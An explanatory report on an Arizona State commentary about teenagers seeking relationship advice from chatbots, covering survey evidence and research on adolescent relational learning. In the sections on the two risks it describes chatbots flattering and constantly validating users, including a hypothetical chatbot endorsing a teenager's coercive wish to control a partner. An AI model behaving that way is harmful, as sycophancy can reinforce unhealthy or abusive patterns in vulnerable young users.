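# Teenagers, AI chatbots and learning to handle relationships

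## What did the researchers warn about in June 2026?

AI chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. They became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and teenagers now use them for homework, information and sometimes advice about other people, such as a parent they fought with or a crush whose messages are hard to read. Psychologists who study adolescence have begun to ask whether and how getting some of that advice from a chatbot affects teenagers' social skills.

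The researchers warned that teenagers who rely on chatbots for help with relationships may skip some of the practice that would otherwise teach them to handle relationships. Arizona State University announced their article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, a medical journal, on 29 June 2026. EducationHQ, an education news site, gave its title as "How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health". Interactional AI here means AI that people talk with. Relational learning means learning to manage conflict, closeness, boundaries and other people's points of view by dealing with people.

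The lead author, Thao Ha, is an associate professor of psychology who has studied teenage couples for about twenty years. Jennifer Figueroa, a doctoral student, and Taren McGray, a postdoctoral researcher, work in her laboratory. According to Arizona State University's *@HEART; Healthy Experiences Across Relationships and Transitions lab (Ha)*, McGray studies sexual and dating victimisation and how digital technology changes it, which may partly explain why the authors fear dating violence, among other harms. The other two authors, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, are high school students in Tucson, aged 16 and 17, who serve on the researchers' youth advisory board.

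### What kind of article it is

The university's announcement, ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, used the word "study" in its headline, and much of the press then used similar language. The journalist Beech wrote of "new research" in *Study warns chatbots pose mental health risk to teens*. Europa Press reported in *Los adolescentes ya usan la IA para pedir consejos sobre amor* (2026) that the researchers had "detected" two important risks.

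Despite what those words imply, the university's account doesn't describe a study that compared teenagers who confide in chatbots with teenagers who don't and found the chatbot users worse off. The researchers drew on other organisations' surveys, discussions with high school students, and what psychologists already know about adolescence. In Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026), a repost of the university's press release with added notes, the editors call the article a peer-reviewed commentary, and "commentary" is accurate. Similar confusion appeared two months earlier in NBC Palm Springs' *The Robot Friend?* (2026), which had "Study Warns" in the headline but later called the article it covered a perspective.

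The researchers reason that adolescents learn to control their emotions, settle conflicts, see another person's side and set boundaries mostly through emotionally charged dealings with friends, partners and family. Many adolescents now use chatbots (64% of American teenagers, in a Pew Research Center survey the researchers cite), and some take to a chatbot what they might have taken to a person. The researchers argue that these teenagers therefore get less practice, or misleading practice, and that weaker relationship skills then leave them more exposed to depression, anxiety and loneliness.

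Some of these steps have more support than others. The claims about adolescence rest on research about people that predates chatbots. Surveys can show that use is widespread, and the students' accounts make it credible that some conversations have moved from people to machines. But according to the university, the authors did not test their prediction that chatbot use leads to weaker skills, and that weaker skills then lead to worse mental health.

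They had little existing research to rely on either. A University of North Carolina team reviewed the published social science on adolescents and AI and judged the field to be "in its earliest stages", in findings published by Hopelab. Most of the developmental work concerned education. Less than 15% of it addressed mental health, and even fewer studies looked at companionship or social development.

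A commentary can still be useful in such a field because it can describe a mechanism early, and precisely enough for someone to test it. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, argued for speed in a March 2026 panel discussion with Ha, which appears in the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026). He estimated that a conventional research project takes six or seven years from idea to outcome, while AI products change from month to month. But a parent can't learn from a commentary how likely the harm is, how large it would be, or which teenagers would suffer it.

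The discussions with students have a similar limit. They are good evidence that teenagers use chatbots in certain ways, and of how they explain doing so. One student told the researchers that "there is almost no way not to use it anymore", and others said age checks do not work. Ortega had not expected so many teenagers to share the same worries, chiefly that AI was replacing human connection. But the university did not report how many students took part or how the researchers chose them, and teenagers who volunteer to advise a relationships laboratory may well have thought about the subject more than their classmates.

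### The two risks

The authors call their first concern relational displacement, or talking to AI instead of other people. The students gave examples: some teenagers go to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a boyfriend or girlfriend, and some ask it for homework help that they could have asked a classmate for.

The homework example shows how broad the idea is. Asking a classmate what an exercise means doesn't teach a teenager to resolve conflict, but a teenager who asks a chatbot instead loses a small occasion for contact. Ha regards such moments as "little building blocks" of later relationships. The possible loss is more direct in the quarrel, because the couple have something to settle and reassurance from a chatbot may take the place of settling it.

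Consulting a chatbot may not displace a conversation with another person. A teenager could calm down with a chatbot at night and talk to their partner the next morning, perhaps more sensibly than they would have otherwise. Displacement, as the researchers use the term, requires that the human conversation doesn't happen or happens less. An example of someone consulting a chatbot doesn't establish that, and much of the later evidence depends on whether human conversation actually decreases.

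The other concern is maladaptive relational learning, which means forming unrealistic or harmful expectations of people through talking to AI. The authors say a chatbot that replies at once and keeps validating the user may strengthen an unhealthy idea that the teenager already had about relationships. It may also accustom the teenager to a level of approval that friends and partners can't match. Over time, they argue, this could reinforce bad relationship patterns and make young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. Ortega said a chatbot is "programmed to like you", and that a person who gets full satisfaction on everything has no obstacles to learn from.

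Ha described the first route more concretely at the March panel. Suppose a slightly coercive teenager wants more control over a partner. If a chatbot endorses that wish, the teenager presses harder, leading to the kind of coercive cycle that researchers already know from violent relationships between people. This illustrates how the harm might work, but Ha did not present it as a recorded case.

The second route depends on chatbots having no needs of their own. Brookings makes this point in a discussion of children's relationships with AI, noting that a chatbot can still listen, remember, praise and even disagree. But nobody has to comfort it or make up with it after hurting its feelings, so a teenager could have hundreds of pleasant conversations with it without once having to give way.

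One conversation can involve both risks, but each can also occur without the other. A girl who talks to a flattering chatbot and still sees her friends as much as ever has displaced nothing, though she may be picking up odd expectations about relationships. A boy who takes every problem to a blunt, sensible chatbot gets no flattery, but he may still be avoiding his friends. A study of how often chatbots agree with their users is therefore relevant to maladaptive relational learning but provides very little evidence about displacement, for which time-use data are more useful.

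Neither worry was new in June. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), an opinion article in the January issue of *JAMA Pediatrics*, had already listed the displacement of authentic human connection among the possible harms. It also listed AI's tendency to agree with users, which might reinforce bad behaviour, and the lack of negotiation and sacrifice in relationships with AI. In February, Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported much the same pair of risks in its coverage of a study of American youths' use of generative AI apps. The Arizona State warning was new mainly in giving a developmental account of why the risks would matter at this age, and in having teenagers among its authors. The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they are making the same plausible prediction from the same facts about chatbots and adolescence rather than reporting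 separate observations of harm.

### What the authors grant

The researchers accept that a chatbot offers immediate guidance without judgement, and they did not tell teenagers to stop using AI. They expect the benefits to be greatest for young people who have trouble getting help elsewhere: those who live in rural areas, are disabled, are LGBTQIA+ or have little access to counselling. One student said that AI is "cheaper than a therapist" and makes information available to people who might not seek support. The researchers also think a suitably designed chatbot could help a teenager reflect and then steer them back towards other people. They called for more research and for investment in relationship education and counselling.

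Ha had gone further in March, saying that for some young people AI "can be a lifesaver". In Ha's experience, Arizona's public schools give very little attention to social and emotional development, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot's advice may be no advice. This complicates the displacement argument, because a teenager with nobody to ask has no conversation for a chatbot to displace. Ha thought that some teenagers may gain while others, especially those who already feel unseen or struggle with their mental health, may quickly become dependent.

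### General-purpose chatbots and AI companions

The university's announcement used "AI companionship" in its headline and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Replika and Character.AI together, though they are different kinds of product. Developers build general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, from summarising documents to writing code. Replika and Character.AI, according to the Child Mind Institute, let users create a highly customised character and treat it as a friend or partner. Both kinds run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict likely words and produce fluent replies.

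The line between AI companions and general-purpose chatbots is blurry in practice, because people confide in both. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, defines the two types separately but concludes that the distinction is not meaningful for policy. According to the report, the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features such as flattery and a human-like manner, however the product is marketed. "AI companion" can therefore mean a product sold as a friend or any chatbot that somebody treats as one. Surveys' figures differ partly because they use different meanings of the term.

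How a teenager uses a chatbot probably matters more than which one it is. Asking it about a person is different from having a relationship with it. At the March panel, Alison Lee, who leads research at an organisation that studies human connection in the age of AI, described a November 2025 survey of young people who used AI for help with their emotions or for relationship advice. They were asked what they had used it for, and Lee's team used AI to sort about 1,500 answers. Many respondents were venting or working out what they felt. Others wanted help with a conflict, such as a fight with a father in which both had said harsh things. A third large group wanted help interpreting a signal, such as whether someone who made eye contact liked them.

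In all of these cases, the teenager is still trying to handle a human relationship, and will still have to face the father or the girl. If anything is lost, it may be the talk with a friend who would once have given an opinion on the eye contact, or the teenager's own attempt to read it. When a chatbot plays a girlfriend, it is itself the other party and may replace a human relationship entirely. The researchers' warning covers both uses, but evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

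### What different studies can show

A cross-sectional study measures people once, which is a good way to find out how common something is but a poor way to find out what causes it. One recent example is a survey that the polling firm SSRS (2026) ran between 18 and 26 March 2026 among 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Common Sense Media (2026), the advocacy group behind the survey, examined loneliness alongside frequent AI use. If frequent users turn out to be lonelier, using the chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have started using it because they were lonely, or something else, such as a change of school, may have led to both.

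Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, so they can at least show which came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, with social motives and a wish to escape linking them. That result doesn't rule out harm in the other direction, since an anxious teenager could turn to a chatbot and then grow more anxious. But it means that comparing heavy and light users at a single moment will tend to make chatbots look worse than they are.

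In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who gets the chatbot, so the groups are alike on average in everything else and a difference in outcome can be attributed to the chatbot. Ha mentioned experiments of this kind among adults, typically lasting a week or two, in which loneliness fell somewhat, and compared the effect to a Band-Aid. The design is strong, but the participants were not adolescents, and two weeks is very short for learning how to argue with someone you love. Researchers also could not reasonably assign 14-year-olds to several years with an AI romantic partner. Most of the evidence on effects that build up slowly will therefore have to come from following teenagers who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Ha's team plans to do this with 300 adolescents and their partners over 18 months. The analysis will have to account for why some of them turned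 to a chatbot.

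## How many teenagers ask chatbots about their relationships?

Probably between a fifth and a third of teenagers in the United States and Canada have asked a chatbot for advice about people in their lives. This estimate is rough because researchers have mostly asked about related subjects, such as emotional support, companionship or mental health. In the one national American survey with a separate question about relationship advice, students could answer for their friends as well as for themselves. Quoted figures range from 12% to 43%, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in what researchers asked.

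Chatbot use in general is easier to measure. The 64% that the Arizona State researchers cite comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported that, of all the teenagers surveyed, 57% had used a chatbot to look for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork, but only 16% for casual conversation and 12% to "get emotional support or advice". Among the teenagers who use chatbots, the last two figures were 25% and 18%.

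The sample is good because the polling firm Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling and supplies internet access to households that lack it. But teenagers could take part only if a parent agreed, and 449 otherwise eligible parents did not. Some teenagers may also not have reported confiding in a chatbot, since 58% of the parents said they would not be OK with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one, the only use on the list that a majority of parents opposed.

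### What the 43% figure measures

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the survey question closest to the Arizona State researchers' concern. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), its report on the 2024–25 school year, found that 43% of high school students answered yes about getting advice from AI on relationships with friends, family or romantic partners. 42% answered yes about using AI as a friend or companion, and 19% about having a romantic relationship with it. Arizona State's announcement presented these figures as shares of teenagers who do these things themselves.

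Laird and colleagues asked 1,030 students whether they *or a friend of theirs* had talked to AI in each of these ways, so the results don't show how many students had done so themselves. A girl who has never used a chatbot should answer yes if her best friend has asked one about boys. The press release, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, includes the same qualification, but people can easily drop it when they shorten the finding to a single number.

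A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each student answered for themselves and one friend, and that friends' habits were unrelated. If 25% of students had asked AI for relationship advice, the chance that neither had would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so about 44% of students would answer yes. If each student answered for themselves and three friends, an individual share of only 13% would produce nearly the same result. In reality, friends tend to behave alike and students don't know everything their friends do, so individual use would have to be somewhat higher than in this calculation to produce 43%. Still, 43% is best read as an upper limit, and the true share is probably well below it.

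The 19% refers to romance *with* an AI, so it doesn't cover a boy who asks ChatGPT how to word a message to his girlfriend. The wording about friends may also inflate this figure more than the 43%. Students are likely to gossip about a classmate who dates a chatbot, so one such classmate could lead several of them to answer yes, but they may never hear that a friend asked a chatbot about a quarrel.

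### Why the other estimates disagree

A broad definition can produce very large numbers. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried an AI companion at least once. That is more than the 64% who told Pew a few months later that they used any chatbot. Presumably the 72% includes many teenagers who tried one once and didn't consider themselves users.

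About one in three teenagers in the same survey had used an AI companion for social interaction and relationships. This category covers emotional support, friendship, role-play, romantic interactions and conversation practice, so it includes teenagers who played out a fantasy adventure with a character, even if they never mentioned a real person.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports the March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, which has narrower questions and a different base. Among the 86% of children who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 40% had used it to practise conversations or social skills. Multiplying these shares by 86% gives about 32% and 34% of all children.

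That still leaves a gap between 32% and Pew's 12%. Age can't explain it, because the younger children in the March survey lower its average. Only 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems, compared with 39% of those aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17. With non-users included, the shares for the two older groups are roughly 35% and 44%, so the gap is wider when we compare teenagers of the same ages. The half-year between the surveys doesn't explain much either. Even if this kind of use were growing by half every year, 12% in the autumn would have risen to only about 15% by March.

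Wording is a likelier explanation. "Discussing your feelings or personal problems" would cover asking what a friend meant by a cold text message, but a teenager might not think of that as getting emotional support. Common Sense Media also let children choose from a range of frequencies, while Pew offered only yes or no. Of the 37% of AI users who had discussed feelings or problems, 14 percentage points come from children who do so less than once a month, and some of them might have said no if asked only yes or no. Common Sense Media also defined AI more broadly, including search summaries and image generators, though children seem unlikely to discuss problems with either.

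In a survey by The Jed Foundation, an American mental health organisation, a little more than one in ten students talked to AI for companionship, nearly a third used it for relationship or problem-solving advice, and nearly three in five used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely (*JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). Differences between samples can't explain the gaps between these figures, because the same students answered all the questions.

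The largest of the three shares is also the vaguest, because a student can use AI while stressed without mentioning another person. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), for example, a 15-year-old who was afraid of failing a chemistry test kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The "nearly a third" is more relevant to relationships, and those students did answer for themselves. But that figure also includes advice on other problems, and it comes from schools and districts that take part in the foundation's programmes and may not resemble others.

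More clinical wording seems to produce lower figures. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes a nationally representative study by Surgo Health in which only 12% of young people with mental health struggles said they had used generative AI for mental health support. That group would presumably use it more than their peers. Some of them may well have talked to a chatbot about a bad week without thinking of it as mental health support.

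RAND, an American research organisation, avoided some of this difficulty by naming everyday emotions. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, defined as advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. This would include a teenager who asked for advice when she was furious with her father or nervous about an exam, but probably not one who calmly asked whether a classmate liked him.

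| Survey | When | Respondents | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and colleagues | 2024–25 school year | 1,030 students in grades 9–12 | Advice on relationships, by the student *or a friend* | 43% |
| Common Sense Media | Published July 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Using an AI companion for social interaction and relationships | About 1 in 3 |
| McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
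| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| The Jed Foundation | October 2025–April 2026 | More than 5,500 middle and high school students | Relationship or problem-solving advice | Nearly 1 in 3 |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |

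### How fast it is growing, and who does it

Most of these surveys can't show a trend, because no two of them used the same question. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) can, because it compares the 19.2% with 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. The newer share almost equals the 19.8% who had received counselling from a mental health professional. The odds of having asked a chatbot for this kind of advice were more than three times as high among respondents aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14, so the share among school-age teenagers must be below 19%.

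In another Common Sense Media survey, which NPR reported on in October, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. By age 13, nearly three-quarters had used one.

Regular use matters more than one-time use to an argument about lost practice. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all children, discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least weekly. In RAND's survey, 43% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot did so at least monthly, which is about 8% of everyone aged 12 to 21.

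Few children prefer AI to a person for such conversations. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. In the earlier companion survey, though, about a third of companion users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with the AI instead of a real person. The results are compatible, since a teenager who usually goes to a friend may still take one difficult subject to a chatbot.

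Girls and boys seem to differ more in what they use chatbots for than in whether they use them. McClain and colleagues found that they used chatbots at similar rates and generally for the same tasks. In RAND's survey, however, female respondents had about twice the odds of male respondents of having sought mental health advice from a chatbot. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) found that, among American chatbot users, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw a chatbot as a potential friend. A study that counts only mental health advice will therefore tend to find more girls, while one that counts companionship may find more boys.

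The differences between ethnic groups are larger. In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. The margin of error for Black teenagers was nearly eight percentage points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But Common Sense Media found a similar pattern for practising conversations, which 52% of Black, 48% of Latino and 35% of White AI users had done.

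### Outside the United States

The largest study with a usable question comes from Canada. University of Ottawa researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in Grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports that 8,408 of them, about 21%, said they had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. The share who had asked about relationships may be lower, since the question also covered feelings. But the sample included children as young as nine, so the share among teenagers would be higher if use rises with age in Ontario as it does in the United States. The students came from four school boards, so the result may not hold for the whole province.

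Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The advice could have been about anything, including what to study or eat. Daily use of AI ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. The American figures that dominate this debate therefore come from one of the surveyed countries where young people use AI least often.

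In November and December 2025, Bickham and colleagues put more specific questions to about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in three countries. In Brazil, 34% frequently used chatbots to socialise and 34% to express thoughts and feelings, compared with 30% and 31% in the United States and 13% and 14% in France. French teenagers were also much less likely to regularly ask AI for advice on any topic. Local attitudes to technology may explain part of the difference, as Brazilian adults are far more likely than French adults to use AI and to think that technology has improved social connections.

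The American results from that survey are hard to reconcile with Pew's. In the autumn of 2025, Pew found that 25% of teenage chatbot users had *ever* used one for casual conversation, yet a month or two later 30% of the American users in the three-country survey said they *frequently* used one to socialise. Socialising is, if anything, narrower than casual conversation, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two teams may have reached different kinds of teenagers, and any of these percentages may be off by more than a few points.

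Teenagers can also come across a chatbot without looking for one. Snapchat, a messaging app that many teenagers use with close friends, added a chatbot named My AI in February 2023 and opened it to all users for free that April. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 students at five secondary schools in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, that August and September and found that 69.8% had already sent it something. This figure counts anyone who had ever sent My AI a message, so a student who typed "hello" to try it out counted the same as one who told it about a break-up.

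The Flemish students' reactions suggest that many of the exchanges meant little to them. Vanhoffelen and colleagues asked users how often they felt various emotions after chatting with My AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Positive emotions such as happiness or inspiration averaged 2.04, and negative ones such as distress averaged 1.58. Younger students were more likely to have used My AI and reported more positive emotions afterwards, though the differences were small. In the American pattern, by contrast, older teenagers confide in AI more. Younger teenagers may be more willing to play with a chatbot that appears among their friends, while older ones have more personal problems to bring to it. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because they didn't ask why the students used My AI or what they talked about.

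### What adults know about it

In RAND's survey, 63% of the respondents who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody about it. That is about 12% of everyone aged 12 to 21, although the 63% is based on only around 190 people. Keeping quiet is not necessarily a sign of shame or dependence, since few teenagers would mention looking something up in a search engine either. But parents and doctors who wait for a teenager to bring up the chatbot will usually not find out about it.

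Parents underestimate even ordinary use. In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, against 64% of the teenagers themselves, and 28% of parents weren't sure. About four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that over two-thirds of parents and students agreed that parents have no idea how students are interacting with AI, and 38% of students found it easier to talk to AI than to their parents. (Students answered that last question about themselves, so the 38% doesn't share the problem with the 43%.) In the March 2026 survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion.

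Surveys with fixed answers don't reveal much about the conversations teenagers have with chatbots. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) instead uses posts from Reddit, a large discussion site with separate communities for teenagers and for parents. The researchers searched 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026 for the names of chatbots and related words, then used a language model to pick out posts about young people using chatbots for companionship, emotional support, role-play or similar purposes. This left 1,489 posts from teenagers' communities and 139 from parents'. A second model labelled what each post was about, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own.

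Teenagers wrote most often about emotional support and personal advice, which appeared in 31% of their posts and 19% of the parents' posts. They described asking about friendships and romantic relationships, and some had turned to a chatbot because they had no family to confide in. A few mentioned people who use chatbots to write messages to their partners. One parent described a chat log in which their daughter sought advice about quarrels with her friends.

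Parents wrote most about romantic and sexual use, which came up in 36% of their posts and 25% of teenagers'. Parents described sexual or otherwise age-inappropriate content as a risk in 47% of their posts, compared with only 6% of teenagers'. Teenagers worried more about becoming attached to or dependent on the chatbot (19%), a risk parents mentioned nearly as often (16%).

Berkane and colleagues think these differences depend on what parents can see. A son who talks to a character until two in the morning is visibly tired, and a sexual message stands out to anyone who reads the log, but a complaint about a friend looks like any other conversation. The explanation is plausible, but the posts would look much the same if parents noticed all three and wrote only about the ones that alarmed them. A mother who finds a chat about a quarrel at school, for example, may see no reason to ask strangers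 for help.

The percentages are also shares of posts, so they don't show how many teenagers use chatbots in each way. The parents and teenagers who posted were not from the same families, and some of the parents had much younger children. With only 139 posts from parents, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but a gap as wide as 47% to 6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the researchers are right about visibility, the methods parents most often described would do little to uncover relationship advice. Parents wrote about restricting access in 39% of their posts and about monitoring the child's activity in 37%. Nearly a third of posts described talking to the child about rules or risks. Only four posts, about 3%, mentioned using the chatbot with the child.

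## How do teenagers learn to handle relationships?

The Arizona State researchers' warning depends on the long-standing claim that teenagers learn to handle relationships mainly by having them, and that what they learn affects their later relationships and mental health. Research supports this, but less strongly than the researchers' public statements suggest. Teenagers with good friendships tend to have slightly better romantic relationships as adults. But in Ha's own films of teenage couples, how well they handled conflict didn't predict whether they stayed together, and most follow-up studies don't measure practice at handling relationships.

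### How a quarrel becomes a habit

Suppose a 15-year-old boy sees his girlfriend laughing with someone else at a party. He feels so jealous that he can think of little else, and he tells her to stop talking to the other boy. She may agree, get angry or ask what is bothering him. Her reaction teaches him what can happen when he makes demands, so he becomes a little more or less likely to make one next time. After many such episodes, he has a usual response and no longer has to work out what to do.

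At the panel discussion in March, which the Center for the Developing Adolescent recorded, Ha described watching couples go through these steps on film. Some dismissed the subject and said they were never jealous. Others went straight to an accusation. The couples who seemed more mature to Ha admitted they sometimes felt jealous and said they talked about it. Some teenagers set very firm limits, for example on whom their partner could talk to or whether their partner could use Instagram. The partner then either gave in or objected, and the first teenager had to deal with that. Ha believes that practising these small responses gives teenagers a "menu" of reactions that they carry through life.

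The other person's freedom to react is an important part of how teenagers learn to handle relationships. Furman, McDunn and Young (2008) point out that either friend can end a friendship, while a teenager usually can't leave their family. They see this as one reason peer relationships involve much more give and take. A teenager may lose a friend after an unfair outburst, while their mother will probably still be there. Friends are also at a similar stage of development, so they may understand the intensity of each other's feelings better than parents do.

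Practice doesn't always teach the right lesson, though. Alison Lee told the panel about a high school girl who didn't know how to approach a friend after an argument. The girl's group chat went quiet, and she realised that the others had started a new one without her. Then she saw a picture of them together, captioned "real ones only". This reaction gave her no chance to practise making up. To learn how to repair a friendship, a teenager probably needs someone willing to let them try again.

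### What Ha's films of couples found

Ha, Overbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?*, studied 80 heterosexual Dutch couples with an average age of 15 and a half. Each partner chose a topic from a list of eight common sources of conflict, including jealousy, cheating, disliked friends and lateness. The couple then sat in a private room at school and talked on camera, first about winning the lottery and planning a party, then about the boy's topic, then the girl's, and finally about happy memories. Each conversation lasted four and a half minutes. After four minutes, a knock on the door signalled that they had 30 seconds left to settle the matter.

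Trained observers watched the recordings and coded each teenager's emotions from moment to moment, using facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. The teenagers also filled in questionnaires about how they handled conflict. The researchers repeated the filming and questionnaires one and two years later, and in the fourth year they checked who was still together.

Over the three years 68 of the 80 couples broke up, and neither the questionnaires nor the films reliably predicted which ones. The researchers had expected couples who resolved conflicts well, or recovered from them quickly, to last longer, because earlier research had found this among married couples. The nearest exception was that boys who showed more positive emotion after the knock seemed less likely to break up (a hazard ratio of 0.53, where 1 would mean no difference), but this result didn't meet the very strict threshold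 the researchers had set because they were running many tests.

Ha and colleagues suggest that teenagers date for company, fun and attraction more than for a lasting commitment, so how they handle conflict may not yet decide whether they stay together. Breaking up is also a poor measure of skill at this age. A girl who is good at setting boundaries might leave a possessive boyfriend sooner than a girl who isn't. The result removes one obvious piece of evidence that conflict skills matter to teenagers, but it doesn't show that those skills are useless to them.

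The same data show little sign that these couples got better at handling conflict with practice. On a five-point scale, boys' average rating of their own constructive problem-solving went from 3.78 in the first year to 3.77 in the third, and girls' went from 3.65 to 3.69. This is weak evidence, since only 26 of the original couples were still together by the third year and a 17-year-old may judge themselves more harshly than a 15-year-old. Yearly filming is also too infrequent to catch someone adjusting after a bad argument. Rogers (2017) surveyed 88 teenage couples twice a week for 12 weeks for a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State, but studied how romantic experiences related to bad moods, not whether anyone's responses changed.

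The evidence on depression is stronger but harder to interpret. In *The Blues of Adolescent Romance*, Ha, Dishion and colleagues (2013) compared the emotions that the same 80 couples showed during conflict with their symptoms of depression two years later, accounting for the symptoms each teenager had at the start. Girls whose spells of anger, contempt, sadness or other negative emotion lasted longer had more symptoms two years later, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32. A girl who was one standard deviation above average on this measure had symptoms about a third of a standard deviation higher than otherwise expected. The link between girls' negative emotions and their boyfriends' later symptoms was about as strong, at 0.36. Boys' negative emotions predicted neither partner's symptoms, but the difference between boys and girls was not statistically significant.

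Teenagers who showed longer spells of positive emotion, such as humour and affection, during conflict also had more symptoms of depression later (0.22 for boys and 0.23 for girls). The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that strong emotion, positive or negative, may be a sign that teenagers find it hard to control themselves in a conflict. Some couples may also have been joking to avoid the subject.

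Depression may also make teenagers handle conflict worse. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents with more depressive symptoms went on to have more conflict and solve problems less constructively over five years. A teenager who is already depressed may snap at a partner, be rejected and feel worse, so the problem may not start with a lack of practice.

At the March panel, Ha said that failing to resolve conflicts also predicts later loneliness and anxiety. The two Dutch papers examined break-ups and depression, so they can't support that part of the claim.

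### Whether teenage friendships affect adult relationships

Larger studies have followed people for longer, though they rely on questionnaires. *The association between parent–child and peer relationship quality in adolescence* (Marabel‐Whitburn, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used data on 1,117 Australians and 1,512 Dutch people. In early adolescence, participants answered questions such as whether their parents and friends respected their feelings. Between the ages of 19 and 28, they rated their relationships with their partners.

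In both countries, good relationships with parents or friends predicted better relationships with partners, with coefficients between 0.07 and 0.12. For people who had got on well with both parents and friends, the coefficients were between 0.13 and 0.19. Finding the same pattern in two countries makes it more believable, but the links are small, so knowing how well a 12-year-old gets on with their friends would barely help predict how happy they will be with a partner at 25.

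The link may not come from practice either. The questions about friends measured whether the friendships were good, not whether the child was learning to manage disagreements. A child's easy-going nature may bring them considerate friends and, later, a contented partner. The researchers adjusted for temperament, earlier mental health and several family characteristics, but no survey can capture everything that makes someone pleasant to be with.

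Other research comes closer to measuring skill. *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality*, a ten-year study of young people, reports that earlier studies lasting four to seven years generally found weak to moderate links between teenage friendships and later romance. In one of those earlier studies, people who had resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 were more committed to their partners as young adults and less hostile towards them. *Children will Love Like You Do* found, in two groups of 164 and 272 adolescents, that the quality of friendships predicted the quality of romantic relationships a year later.

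But Marabel‐Whitburn and colleagues describe a study in which closeness to friends at 17 had almost no connection with romantic relationships at 20, once the researchers accounted for family life, personality and the ability to regulate emotions. One would expect this if good friendships and good romances often have the same causes. However, friendships may also teach emotional control, in which case adjusting for it would hide part of their effect.

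### Whether adolescence is a sensitive period

A sensitive period is a stage of life when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would earlier or later. If adolescence is such a period for social learning, practice missed at 15 would be harder to make up than practice missed at 25.

In *Social thinning in a digital age*, McCrory and Chokhani note that brain regions involved in social thinking, emotional control and reward develop dramatically during adolescence. Nick Allen told the March panel that as the frontal lobes develop, teenagers become better able to think about abstract things like their own reputation, and so also to worry about it. McCrory and Chokhani argue that teenagers need many kinds of relationships, from casual acquaintances to close friends, to learn whom to trust and what other people intend.

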